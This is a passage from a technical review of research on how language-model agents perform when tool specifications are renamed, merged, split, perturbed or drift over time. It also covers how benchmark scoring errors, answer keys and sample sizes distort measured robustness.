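The groups probably differ in the kind of edit as well as its size. In the published examples, replacing a description counts as an incorrect edit, adding a tool as a redundant one, and removing a tool or changing a list of values as a missing one. The counts fit this pattern, since the 19 removed tools and 6 changed lists add up to 25, one missing edit for each task. If the pattern holds throughout, the table compares false information with absent and surplus information, and the effect of that difference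 can't be separated from the effect of size. To isolate size, a tester would have to make small and large edits of the same kind to the same tasks.

Replacing descriptions also increased the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) used in successful runs, by an average of 97,616. Removing a tool added 11,652, and adding false tools reduced the average by 19,691. A few very long runs can produce such differences. Across all types of edit, Hunyuan-3-High's mean token use per success rose by 73%, while the median hardly changed. Xu and colleagues connect the high token use under incorrect tool edits with agents guessing at an interface. In the run they describe, however, the false information about the tools was in the notes from an earlier conversation, not in the tool specification.

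### A false claim that the menu did not permit

In the published example of a replaced description, the description of `read_text_file` was rewritten to say that the tool can read only files with certain extensions. Xu and colleagues class this false limit as an incorrect edit, but the menu for incorrect tool edits permits only changes to spelling, case, naming and indexing.

The prompts define an incorrect edit in two different ways, which may explain the mismatch. The selector's instructions define it broadly, as replacing valid information with something false, inconsistent or incompatible with the interface. The generator's instructions define it as a realistic human error, such as a typing or configuration mistake, that an agent can recover from. The example fits the selector's definition much better than the generator's menu.

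The verifier could have approved this edit while following its rules. Only the tool specification changed, the goal stayed the same, and an agent could discover the tool's true behaviour by trying it on another file. The verifier's instructions restrict it to the four checks, and none of them tests whether the edit came from the menu, although a fifth check could have done so.

Xu and colleagues attribute the 21.1-point drop to false descriptions, but their list of allowed changes also includes descriptions with nothing worse than spelling mistakes. They print only one of the 19 edits in the group. If most of the others were equally false, the drop measures how much believing bad documentation hurts agents. If many were only misspelled, false descriptions explain the results for only part of the group, and chance becomes a more likely explanation for the rest.

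The paper does not report how many candidates the verifier rejected, so it is unclear whether it rejected any. It also reports no human check of the candidates the verifier accepted. Having people review a sample would show what the verifier missed, which matters because a model can approve a faulty edit. In AgentRobustBench, for example, GPT-5.4 gave the faulty edit "Variance measure" a passing score.

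These variants would not be equivalent to the originals even if the verifier were perfect. Redundant edits come closest, because every old solution still works, but in AgentPerturb the server has no program to run the added tools, such as a `zip_folder` tool for compressing files.

Faults like these occur in real software. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a program built around a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them, and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Most often, the description overstated what the code could do, whereas the false limit on `read_text_file` understates what the tool can do. Tools also go missing in real software. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 19 reported issues in which a server's tools existed in the code but were missing, duplicated or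 otherwise unusable in practice.

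## Schema operators: rewriting an interface by program and checking it by execution

AgentPerturb's verifier assessed, mostly from the text, whether an agent could still use an altered tool. A tester can rely much less on such assessments by having a program write both the variant and its adapter, then running a known solution through them. Liu and colleagues did this in September 2026 with nine coded *operators*, each of which rewrites a specification in a fixed way. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reworded the users' requests but wrote none of the specifications.

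### Nine ways to rewrite a call

Suppose a shop has a tool called `cancel_order`, and an agent needs to cancel order A17 because it is late. With the original specification, the agent would write `cancel_order(order_id="A17", reason="late")`. The invented examples below show what it would write after each operator changes the specification.

| Operator | Change to the specification | What the agent writes |
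|---|---|---|
| Merge | Combines several tools into one | `manage_order(action="cancel_order", order_id="A17", reason="late")` |
| Split | Makes a separate tool for each value of an argument | `cancel_order_reason_late(order_id="A17")` |
| Nest arguments | Groups arguments inside an object | `cancel_order(options={"order_id": "A17", "reason": "late"})` |
| Rename | Adds a prefix to the tool's name or replaces it with a code | `shop_cancel_order(order_id="A17", reason="late")` |
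| Strip descriptions | Deletes all explanations | The original call |
| Reorder arguments | Lists the parameters in another order | The original call |
| Transaction | Requires separate calls to begin, write and commit | Four calls, shown below |
| Reference resolution | Replaces a value with a code that the agent must look up | `resolve_reason(query="late")`, then `cancel_order(order_id="A17", reason_ref="r3")` |
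| Schema discovery | Hides the tools until the agent asks for a list | `list_methods(class="shop")`, then `invoke(class="shop", method="cancel_order", arguments={...})` |

Merging and splitting move the boundaries between tools. If the shop also has a tool called `ship_order`, a merge puts both behind an `action` argument:

```
Original   cancel_order(order_id="A17", reason="late")
           ship_order(order_id="B20", speed="express")

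Merged     manage_order(action="cancel_order", order_id="A17", reason="late")
           manage_order(action="ship_order", order_id="B20", speed="express")
```

The adapter reads `action`, finds the original tool with that name and passes on the other arguments. GitHub (2025) made the same kind of change to its Model Context Protocol server, combining six tools for reading pull requests into one called `pull_request_read`. A call to `get_pull_request_diff` became a call to `pull_request_read` with `method` set to `get_diff`.

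Nesting, renaming, stripping and reordering change how a specification presents a tool, and each action still takes one call. The adapter only has to unpack an object or restore a name. In the published examples, renaming changes tool names but not parameter names.

The last three operators in the table spread one action over several calls. The transaction version of the cancellation looks like this:

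```
begin_cancel_order()                                    returns "t5"
set_cancel_order_order_id(txn_id="t5", order_id="A17")
set_cancel_order_reason(txn_id="t5", reason="late")
commit_cancel_order(txn_id="t5")
```

The adapter stores the values and calls the back end only at the commit. An agent that forgets the last call has cancelled nothing.

### Replaying the reference solution

Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of the original actions that complete it. A variant passes only if this solution, rewritten for the variant and run through the adapter, reproduces those actions and leaves the environment in the same final state. If a faulty adapter dropped `reason` from the merged call, for example, the reconstructed cancellation would lack its reason and the variant would fail.

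Liu and colleagues ran about 50,000 of these checks. They found three errors in the code that transforms the specifications, all before any agent was tested. Checking every task under every variant would have taken about 85,000 runs, so they apparently left some combinations out.

Replay starts from the answer, so it shows only that a correct call exists. This limit matters for one of the merged layouts below, and it means replay must be combined with other checks.

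### The test and one model's scores

The main environment has 168 tools in 12 invented domains, such as home heating, car navigation and calendars. Each of its 2,748 tasks is one request that needs one to six original calls. An agent succeeds only if it performs exactly the reference actions, in any order, so even a harmless repeated action counts as a failure. The agents had current documentation, and if a call didn't fit the variant, they received an error and could try again.

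Nine open models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, attempted every task with 32 specifications: the original and 31 variants. Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted the tasks with 13 of them. These are the scores of Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models, on a 0 to 1 scale:

| Kind of change | Specification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.77 |
| Boundaries between tools | All of a domain's tools merged into one | 0.36 |
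| | All 168 tools merged into 12, one per domain | 0.66 |
| | Split by listed values | 0.76 |
| | Split by numeric range | 0.76 |
| Presentation of one tool | Arguments nested | 0.77 |
| | Domain added to tool names | 0.70 |
| | Descriptions removed | 0.78 |
| | Arguments reordered | 0.78 |
| Several calls per action | Transaction | 0.28 |
| | Reference resolution | 0.77 |
| | Schema discovery | 0.07 |

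### Changes to the surface

Nesting arguments, removing descriptions and reordering arguments changed every open model's score by 4 points or less. Replacing tool names with codes such as `fn_1748c5` lowered most models' scores by no more than 3 points, although Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.54 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues conclude that names and descriptions largely duplicate each other, so most models can work with either one alone. But in PIPE, some agents trained on recorded runs lost most of their score when the names changed.

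Qwen3-4B scored 7 points lower when each tool's name included its domain, as in `climate_set_thermostat`, but nearly all of the drop came from a longer tool list. This variant shows the agent all 168 tools at once, whereas the original specification shows only the 13 to 18 in the task's domain. Liu and colleagues ran a control with all 168 tools under their original names, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.71, almost as low as with the renamed tools.

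Each closed model's score varied by 32 points across the 13 specifications, and the closed models did worst with the prefixed names and with the 168 tools merged into 12. Both variants expose the full catalogue, so the length of the list is the likely cause here too, though the control test did not include the closed models.

Even so, a prefix can affect an agent's performance. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* reports that choosing between a prefix and a suffix had "non-trivial effects" in the company's own evaluations, and that these varied by model. It gives no figures.

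### Merging depends on the layout and on the grouping

Splitting tools did little harm, even when it multiplied their number by ten. Liu and colleagues report that merging each domain's tools into one lowered the open models' scores by a median of 19 points, though the individual drops in their appendix have a median of 17. The drops ranged from 1 point for Qwen3.5-27B to 79 for Gemma-4-12B.

Much of this spread depends on how the merged tool arranges its arguments. Liu and colleagues tried three layouts:

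- *Flat:* every argument carries the name of its original tool, as in `cancel_order::reason`.
- *Nested:* all the original tools share one `arguments` object.
- *Union:* each original tool has its own object, and the agent fills in exactly one of them.

| Model | Original | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
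| Gemma-4-12B | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

Gemma-4-12B appears unable to use merged tools at all in the flat layout but hardly affected by merging in the union layout, so testing only one layout would give a misleading result.

The nested layout may not be a fair variant. In the published excerpt, the shared object lists every argument of every original tool without indicating which ones each action needs. The flat and union layouts both keep that information. Unless the descriptions supply it, an agent using the nested layout has to guess which arguments go with which action. Replay can't reveal the problem because the reference solution already contains the right arguments. This would also explain why the nested layout hurt even the newest models, which handled flat merging well.

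The choice of which tools to combine also matters. Liu and colleagues merged the 168 tools into 12 groups, once by domain and once at random, and gave the groups neutral names such as `group_01` both times. Qwen3-4B scored 0.66 with the domain groups and 0.23 with the random ones. Seven of the eight models in this comparison did better with the domain groups, by 6 to 46 points. Giving the groups meaningful names added at most 10 points. So a test of merging should use groups that a developer might choose.

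Merging some tools can even raise completion rates. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, wrote four interfaces by hand for each of nine domains, including smart homes, warehouses and healthcare. They tested nine models small enough to run on local hardware. The average completion rate was 0.42 with 8 to 10 tools, 0.49 with four, 0.42 with two and 0.36 with one. With one tool, the agents gave a final answer without calling it in 28.2% of runs.

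These interfaces also differ in how many calls a task takes. In one smart-home task, the reference solution needs eight calls with the largest set of tools, three with the four-tool version, and five with one or two tools. Agents may have done best with the four-tool interface partly because it required fewer calls. Liu and colleagues' merge and split operators avoid this problem because each original action still takes exactly one call.

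### Is one action in several calls just as hard?

The multi-call operators caused the largest losses for most models. The exception was reference resolution, where models that handled the extra lookup scored at least as well as before. The two Qwen3.5 models, the newest of the open models, also scored at least 0.75 on transactions and schema discovery.

These variants preserve meaning, but that doesn't make the work equally hard, since each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

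A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. An average task needs 2.8 original calls with 2.4 arguments each. As a transaction, each action takes one call to begin, one per argument and one to commit, or about 4.4 calls. If all calls are equally likely to succeed and fail independently of one another, then

expected transaction score = (original score)^4.4 = 0.77^4.4 ≈ 0.32.

Qwen3-4B scored 0.28, so the extra length alone could explain nearly all of its loss. The same formula gives about 0.45 for the Qwen3.5 models, but they scored far higher. More calls don't necessarily lead to more failures, because writing one argument is easier than composing a whole call, and a capable agent can repair a rejected call.

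Schema discovery adds only one call per task, to list the available tools, because every task stays within one domain. The same assumptions predict a score of about 0.70 for Qwen3-4B, but it scored 0.07, so the extra length can't explain the drop. Most failures under this variant were calls with wrong arguments that produced no error. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling the agent to request the list first and use only the names it returned raised the score to 0.52. Much of the original loss therefore came from not following the protocol, which a real product that worked this way would probably document.

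In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced a single lookup with a chain of three, and Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by 86 points. Anthropic advises developers to do the reverse and combine steps that agents often chain, for example in a `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. But some products need separate steps, for example to validate a payment or leave an audit trail.

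It therefore seems best to report multi-call variants separately from renaming and merging, along with the number of calls each solution takes. Otherwise, a tester checking whether an agent depends on a familiar interface could mistake the effect of extra work for inflexibility. The distinction may not matter to a developer who is only choosing between two interfaces.

### Wrong form or wrong choice

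An agent can choose the right action and still write the call incorrectly. In the shop example, it might write `cancel_order(order_id="A17", reason="late")` when the specification has only `manage_order`. The adapter rejects this call, although the intended action is clear.

To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues compared their normal results with a run in which the adapter accepted such calls and carried out the actions they plainly referred to. A higher score in that run means the agent had been choosing the right action but writing the call in the wrong form. With fully merged tools, the score rose by 69 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38 for Qwen3-4B. This recovered almost everything the two models had lost, so merging had barely affected their ability to decide what to do.

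The most common mistake was to call an original tool by name. The merged specification still lists the original names as permitted values of its `operation` argument, so the agent may have read `set_thermostat` there and called it as a tool, rather than recalling a memorised name as in PIPE.

The test misses some failures because it can only accept calls that an agent actually makes. Gemma-4-12B scored zero with fully merged tools, and accepting badly written calls hardly helped. It tended to retry or ask questions until it reached the turn limit. But when Liu and colleagues forced a valid first call with *constrained decoding*, which prevents a model from producing text that breaks a given format, its score rose to 0.50. So a small gain from accepting badly written calls doesn't prove that the agent was choosing the wrong actions.

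Accepting malformed calls sometimes lowered scores. Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher on the 12 merged tools when the adapter rejected its malformed calls, perhaps because the error led it to revise a call whose content was also wrong.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) observed in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that small models often invent plausible tool names. They therefore rename the tools, using names the model is likely to generate. The model generates 32 candidate names from a tool's description, and a program picks the one that most closely resembles many of the others. This reduced calls to nonexistent tools by 80%, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in choosing tools on one benchmark rose from 58.1% to 68.6%. Renaming can make a task easier, so a better score on a variant does not show that the variant is faulty.

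Much stronger models also make errors of form. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) describes a fault with the editing tool in Pi, a program for running coding agents. The tool takes a nested list of text replacements. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote the correct replacement but added an invented field such as `requireUnique`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. The fault disappeared when Ronacher turned on a strict mode that appears to use constrained decoding.

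### Four existing benchmarks

Invented home appliances are convenient for testing these operators because every argument is required and two-thirds have a fixed list of values, which makes them easy to split. To see whether the results hold elsewhere, Liu and colleagues applied the operators to four existing benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, BFCL tests function calling, AutomationBench uses tools from Zapier, and MCP-Atlas uses Model Context Protocol servers. The table shows how the scores of Qwen3.5-27B changed.

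| Specification | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Fully merged | −0.16 | −0.30 | −0.67 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Merged by class | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.41 | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| Descriptions removed | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Transaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
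| Schema discovery | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Merging was by far the most damaging change here, although it had lowered the same model's score by only 1 point in the invented environment. This is probably partly because these runs allowed no corrections. If a call had the wrong form, the program discarded it without an error message, whereas in the main test the agent could try again. Removing descriptions also did more damage on BFCL, whose tools depend on them. The airline results are the least certain, because that set has only 50 tasks and most of the changes in score there could be due to chance.

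Reorganising an agent's tools does not always change its success rate. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, six different sets of tools for fixing software bugs. Each model solved a similar share of the tasks with every set. Five of the sets included a general-purpose command line, and the sixth let the agent write Python, so an agent could usually avoid a tool that didn't suit it. An agent with only the merged tool cannot do this.

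The sets still differed in reliability and in the number of steps agents needed. For Qwen3Coder-30B, adding simple tools for searching and editing files raised the chance of solving a bug in all nine attempts from 2.0% to 9.4%. Agents that wrote Python needed up to 41.6% fewer steps. A robustness test that records only average success would miss these differences.

### How many tasks a tester needs

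A tester who only wants to know which variants are hardest may not need to test all 32 specifications on all 2,748 tasks. Liu and colleagues ranked the specifications by difficulty using random samples of tasks, then compared these rankings with those from the full set, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. The correlation averaged 0.72 with 36 tasks per specification, 0.81 with about 100, and 0.92 with 800.

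They also tried 36 simple instructions generated from each specification, without using the real tasks. These predicted the rankings less well, with a correlation of 0.57. Qwen3-4B, for instance, completed 97% of isolated instructions with the transaction tools but only 28% of the full tasks.

A sample of 100 is enough to tell a score of 0.07 from one of 0.77, but it can't reliably distinguish 0.76 from 0.78, because chance typically moves a score near 0.77 by about 0.04. The sample should also come from the tasks the agent will face, because the ranking from the invented environment did not predict the ranking on τ²-bench.

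### Training on mixed specifications

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 tasks, either with the original specification alone or with a mixture of seven specifications that included it. The mixture also included every specification in the table. They used both supervised training on reference solutions and reinforcement learning.

| Specification | Untrained | Supervised, original | Supervised, mixed | Reinforcement, original | Reinforcement, mixed |
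|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Fully merged | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Transaction | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Reference resolution | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Schema discovery | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

More training on the original tools did little to improve scores on the hardest variants. Training on the mixture raised those scores greatly, and with reinforcement learning it did so without lowering the score on the original specification. Supervised results varied a lot between runs, with scores on the original specification ranging from 0.42 to 0.84 across four runs on the mixture.

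The improvement mostly did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of change. In a separate supervised experiment, scores rose by an average of 14.6 points on the changes used in training and 8.8 on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 on unseen operators. On the four existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mixture raised scores by an average of 3.0 points for the trained variants and 0.3 for the others. An agent that does well after such training has therefore learned particular conventions, and a fair test of its robustness needs kinds of change that were not in its training.

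Badly written calls also have to fail during training. When Liu and colleagues trained the model only on transactions and rejected invalid calls, its score on schema discovery, which it had not practised, rose from 0.07 to 0.49. When the environment carried out invalid calls anyway, the score barely changed. Ronacher suggests a similar cause for the errors in Pi. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, silently removes unknown fields, so if Anthropic trained the newer models in something like it, the training would have done little to stop them from adding such fields. This is a guess about private training methods, but it fits the experiment.

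### What coded operators leave out

An operator can make only the changes that someone thought to program. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary how tools report results and errors. Their operators can delete a description but not reword it, so they can't repeat the paraphrase test in AgentRobustBench. The operators also don't rename parameters, the change that did the most harm in ToolQA-D.

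The operators can also produce unnatural text. The transaction operator creates a tool called `set_set_thermostat_zone` because it adds `set_` to a name that already starts with it. A human developer would notice the repetition, and a language model probably would too.

A tester could combine the two methods by having a language model choose which tools belong together and write their new names and descriptions, then having a coded operator build the specification and the adapter from those choices. Replay would then catch a wrong translation between the old and new calls, but not a misleading name such as ToolQA-D's `ValidateGraphNode`, because an adapter can translate it perfectly.

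## Interface drift tests: translating the answer key and separating scoring errors from failures

Liu and colleagues ran every call, so they could compare what the agents did with what the reference solution did. Many function-calling benchmarks only compare the text of the agent's call with a gold call, without running either, so a tester who renames a parameter must also rename it in the answer key.

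Chattopadhyay and colleagues used two benchmarks of this kind to study *interface drift*, their term for changes developers make to a tool's text, but not its behavior, after an agent is in use.

### One renamed parameter, scored three ways

Stripe's *Renames the parameter for custom settlement timing on the Balance Settings API* (2025), a notice from the payments company, describes a real rename, from `delay_days` to `delay_days_override`. The parameter sets how many days a platform holds the money from a charge before releasing it.

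Suppose a benchmark task asks an agent to set the delay to seven days, and the gold call in the answer key is `set_balance(delay_days=7)` (the tool name is invented). The tester renames the parameter as Stripe did and shows the agent the new specification. A scorer could then compare the agent's call with the original key, compare it with a key translated to use the new name, or run the call and check the account's setting.

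| What the agent writes | Original key | Translated key | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `set_balance(delay_days_override=7)` | Wrong | Right | Right |
| `set_balance(delay_days=7)` | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| `set_balance(delay_days_override="7")` | Wrong | Wrong | Right, if the back end accepts a number sent as text |
| `set_balance(delay_days_override=10)`, then the same call with 7 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

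The original key scores the first two calls backwards because its gold call still uses `delay_days`. It rejects an agent that read the specification and accepts one that wrote the old name out of habit, the fault PIPE was built to find. The error log would also attribute the failure to the agent. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) lists invented parameter names and missing required parameters among the error categories used by the checker in BFCL, one of the two benchmarks. A correct call with a new name could be assigned to either category.

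Chattopadhyay and colleagues translate the gold call into the new names before scoring. A tester can instead use the adapter to translate the agent's call back into the old names and compare it with the original answer key. The two methods agree as long as each new name stands for exactly one old name and the adapter rejects the old names. If the adapter lets old names through, a call that still uses them can match the key and pass when it should fail.

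Some changes require translating values in the answer key as well as names, such as when the variant writes dates differently. Translation also carries over any mistakes already in the key. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports wrong function calls and values in the answer key of ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational tasks. GPT-5 checked every entry against its conversation, and a human reviewer accepted, declined or edited each correction it proposed.

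Scoring by final result avoids translation but introduces other errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 agent runs on four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. Some BFCL tasks compare the final state of a simulator, and agents failed them over punctuation or fields unrelated to the request. In a τ²-bench task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. It got full marks because the benchmark's expected final state was an unchanged database. In a robustness test, an error like this could hide a drop in performance, since an agent too confused by the variant to act would still pass.

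### Small drops from new wording, a larger one from an extra tool

Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote three operators:

- *Description drift* adds an example that uses an outdated field name, or text in a marketing style.
- *Schema drift* renames or reorders the parameters.
- *Candidate-set drift* adds distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with the right one's.

The outdated example is closer to corruption than to a faithful rewrite because it shows the agent a false field name. The schema beside it still has the correct name, so a careful agent can resolve the conflict.

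The interface drift tests ran Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH. In each conversation, several people talk, and the details needed for an API call are scattered across their turns. The model always had current documentation.

| Change | Original score | Score after the change | Drop | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.013 | 4 |
| Parameters | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.007 | 2 |
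| One distractor tool | 0.757 | 0.710 | 0.047 | 14 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.050 | 15 |

The original score varied by three tasks between these runs, even though the original test hadn't changed. A loss of two tasks therefore can't be distinguished from chance, and a loss of four is only slightly stronger evidence of a real effect. Parameter changes did the most harm in ToolQA-D, but its agents read outdated documentation and had to learn the new parameter name from an error message. Here the model only had to copy the name from the specification, which probably explains much of the difference.

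Each original task showed the model a single tool, so adding a distractor gave it a choice for the first time. A distractor might matter much less if the model already had twenty tools to choose from.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' failure records don't support their view that the distractor confused the model about which tool to call. In the run with all three changes, the model failed 22 conversations that it had solved with the original specification. Twenty of the 22 calls were invalid or incomplete, and the other two contained wrong values. The researchers built a repair step, SchemaShield-Lite, which checks each call against the current specification and, if the call is invalid, gives the model the errors and asks for a correction. It raised the DICE score in that run from 0.717 to 0.813. When a call named a tool, the repair step kept that tool, and it still fixed 19 of the 22, so the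 model can't have chosen the distractor very often. More often it wrote a bad call, in many cases without naming any tool.

The BFCL test was harsher, applying three kinds of description edit, three kinds of schema edit and three distractors together to 200 tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.580 and failed 45 tasks it had previously solved. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed 38 such tasks and Llama-4-Scout failed 11. Both scored 0.635, so Llama-4-Scout was probably the weaker model before the changes. GPT-4o-mini fell only from 0.865 to 0.840, a net loss of five tasks.

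The BFCL test combined all the changes, so it can't show which of them lowered the scores. Scores also varied between runs. At the same level of drift, Qwen3.5-9B scored from 0.580 to 0.645, a range more than twice as large as GPT-4o-mini's drop.

### Distractors that are also right answers

A distractor is a fair test only if it is the wrong tool for the task. One that looks like a working tool might be a correct choice. The false tools in AgentPerturb can never be correct because they have no program behind them.

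*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) used language models to add related tools to 200 BFCL tasks. Llama3.1-70B read each user's request and wrote a similar one that the existing tool could not fully handle. For instance, it turned a question about the most points scored in an NBA game into one about the record for assists by a female player. CodeLlama-13B then wrote a tool for the new request in the style of the original tools. The average number of tools per task grew from 2.7 to 5.6.

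Occasionally the new tool did the same job as the old one:

```
Original    sentence.translate(sentence, from, to)
Generated   translate_sent(orig_language, target_language, sentence)
```

An agent could correctly call either, but the answer key contains only the original, so a right answer could add to the drop.

To remove such duplicates, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor joined each tool's name, description and parameter text into one string and converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They discarded a generated tool if the cosine similarity between its embedding *a* and the original tool's embedding *b* was above 0.8:

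cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The filter compares wording, which is only a rough guide to function. Two weather tools may have nearly identical text when their only difference is that one covers past dates and the other future dates, so the filter could throw out a useful distractor. A general web-search tool and a sports-rankings tool have very different text but might answer the same question.

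One published failure shows how hard it is to separate scoring errors from agent failures. A user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League. The preferred call returns that team's ranking, but the agent instead called `football_league.ranking("premier league")`, which returns the whole table. The paper counts this as an error, although the agent could have read Manchester United's ranking from the table.

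The extra tools lowered every model's score. The last four columns break down the failures that the extra tools caused.

| Model | Original | With extra tools | Wrong tool | Wrong number of calls | Wrong parameters | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite3.1-8B | 0.945 | 0.870 | 50% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.925 | 0.870 | 42% | 0% | 32% | 26% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.965 | 0.925 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0% |
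| Llama3.3-70B | 0.945 | 0.905 | 23% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.890 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.975 | 0.965 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |

The most common kind of error varied by model. Granite mostly picked the wrong tool, while Llama3.3 mostly made the wrong number of calls, typically two where one was enough. The percentages are based on few tasks, since Granite's net loss was 15 tasks and Qwen's was two.

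### Right values in the wrong form

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also had Llama3.1-70B rephrase the users' requests without changing their meaning. The rephrasing lowered scores by 8% to 19% in relative terms, far more than the extra tools did, and the drop seems to be largely due to the scorer.

One request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the rephrased version used "Miami,FL". Agents then sent `Miami, FL` as the location. The answer key accepts `Miami`, `Miami, Florida` and `FL`, so it rejects `Miami, FL`, which is correct, and accepts `FL`, which names only the state. Mismatched parameter values made up 70–90% of the errors, and the paper attributes most of the failures to the scoring method. But it does not count how many of the mismatched values were equivalent to accepted ones, and some may have been mistakes by the agents.

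Chattopadhyay and colleagues made such a count on a small scale. They read all 13 calls that the repair step had failed to fix in DICE runs with three other models, in which the step was told which tool was correct. Only two calls were real failures, one with no arguments and one with a wrong amount. The other 11 differed from the key in format or phrasing, as in `regular_season` and `regular season`, `2023-11-10` and `11-10`, or `AI` and `artificial intelligence`.

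A few of the 11 are debatable, because whether a mismatch is harmless depends on what the back end accepts. A person would read `Google` and `GOOGL` as the same company, but a share-price service may accept only the ticker symbol. The count also covers only calls that the scorer rejected, so it doesn't measure how often the scorer accepted a wrong call.

Scoring errors mostly cancel out in the drop only if they affect the original and the variant equally. They may not, because changing a specification can alter how an agent writes its values. For example, renaming `city` to `location` might prompt an agent to write "Paris, France" instead of "Paris".

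Scoring errors made drift appear to help Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, whose DICE score rose from 0.740 to 0.777. Under drift, the model solved 23 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved. But in 15 of the 23 apparent gains, the original call was correct and the scorer had rejected its format. Counting those 15 as correct raises the original score to 0.790, so the score falls by 1.3 points under drift instead of rising by 3.7. The 12 losses may include similar scoring errors, in which case the true drop is smaller.

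A looser comparison would accept more of these values, but it could also accept wrong ones. *UniToolCall* (2026) first standardises both calls and looks for an exact match, then falls back on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of their word sequence two texts share. ROUGE-L gives "transfer 500 dollars to Ann" and "transfer 900 dollars to Ann" a score of 0.8 out of 1.

Another option is to tell the model which values are allowed. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of medical knowledge, originally marked "the entire limb" wrong because its answer key used `entire_limb`. It then added a list of options to each of the 11 questions with this problem and kept exact matching. The wrong options came from earlier model answers or from real alternatives in the same rule, so that the questions would not become trivial. A tester could do the same for a tool's parameters, provided that the original and the variant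 both include the list.

Using a language model to decide doesn't solve the problem. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that the experts disagreed with 29 of 95 verdicts by the model that grades LiveMCPBench. Over 23 complete runs of the same test, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% because both the agent's behavior and the judge's varied. *PluginEval* (2026) records judge failures separately from missing tools and wrong parameters, but still counts them as failed requests.

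Vaghasiya and colleagues got better results with their own benchmark, in which a program checks the facts and a model judges only qualities such as how clearly the agent communicated. The experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and the other 19 were too strict.

The most efficient check for a drift test is probably to read every task whose verdict changed between the original and the variant. For Mistral, that would have been 35 of the 300 tasks.

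### What eleven changelog entries can show

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed their operators themselves, then compared them with the 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, from 2022 to 2026. Nine entries resembled one of the operators, and two were larger restructurings. The paper does not list which entries were in each group, but some of those it cites show how untidy real changes are.

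The `delay_days` rename cleanly matches one of the three operators. A month later, Stripe's *Nests the Balance Settings request object under a new Payments parameter* (2025) announced another change to the same interface, which the operators can't reproduce because none of them nests anything. Stripe's *Replaces line item parameters from the Create Checkout Session endpoint* (2022) replaced five parameters, including `amount` and `currency`, with `price` and `price_data`. This is more than a rename because callers have to rearrange the information.

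Stripe's *Replaces Upcoming Invoice API methods with the Create Preview Invoice API* (2025) describes the replacement as equivalent, but includes a warning that callers can no longer preview a customer's next invoice across all subscriptions. A task that needed such a preview would become impossible, so this change does not preserve meaning.

Notion's changes are similarly mixed. *Changes by version* records that the company renamed `archived` to `in_trash` in both requests and responses in March 2026, whereas the drift operators don't change responses. In September 2025, Notion restructured its database interface by splitting it in two and introducing a new kind of ID.

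Tool lists can also change quickly. According to Notion's *Changelog* (2026), the company cut its content-search tools for AI assistants to one on 7 October 2026 and added a separate tool for connected sources on 20 October. An older tool, `notion-ai-search`, is no longer listed but still works if an agent calls it by name, so an agent with outdated documentation would get no error, unlike in ToolQA-D.

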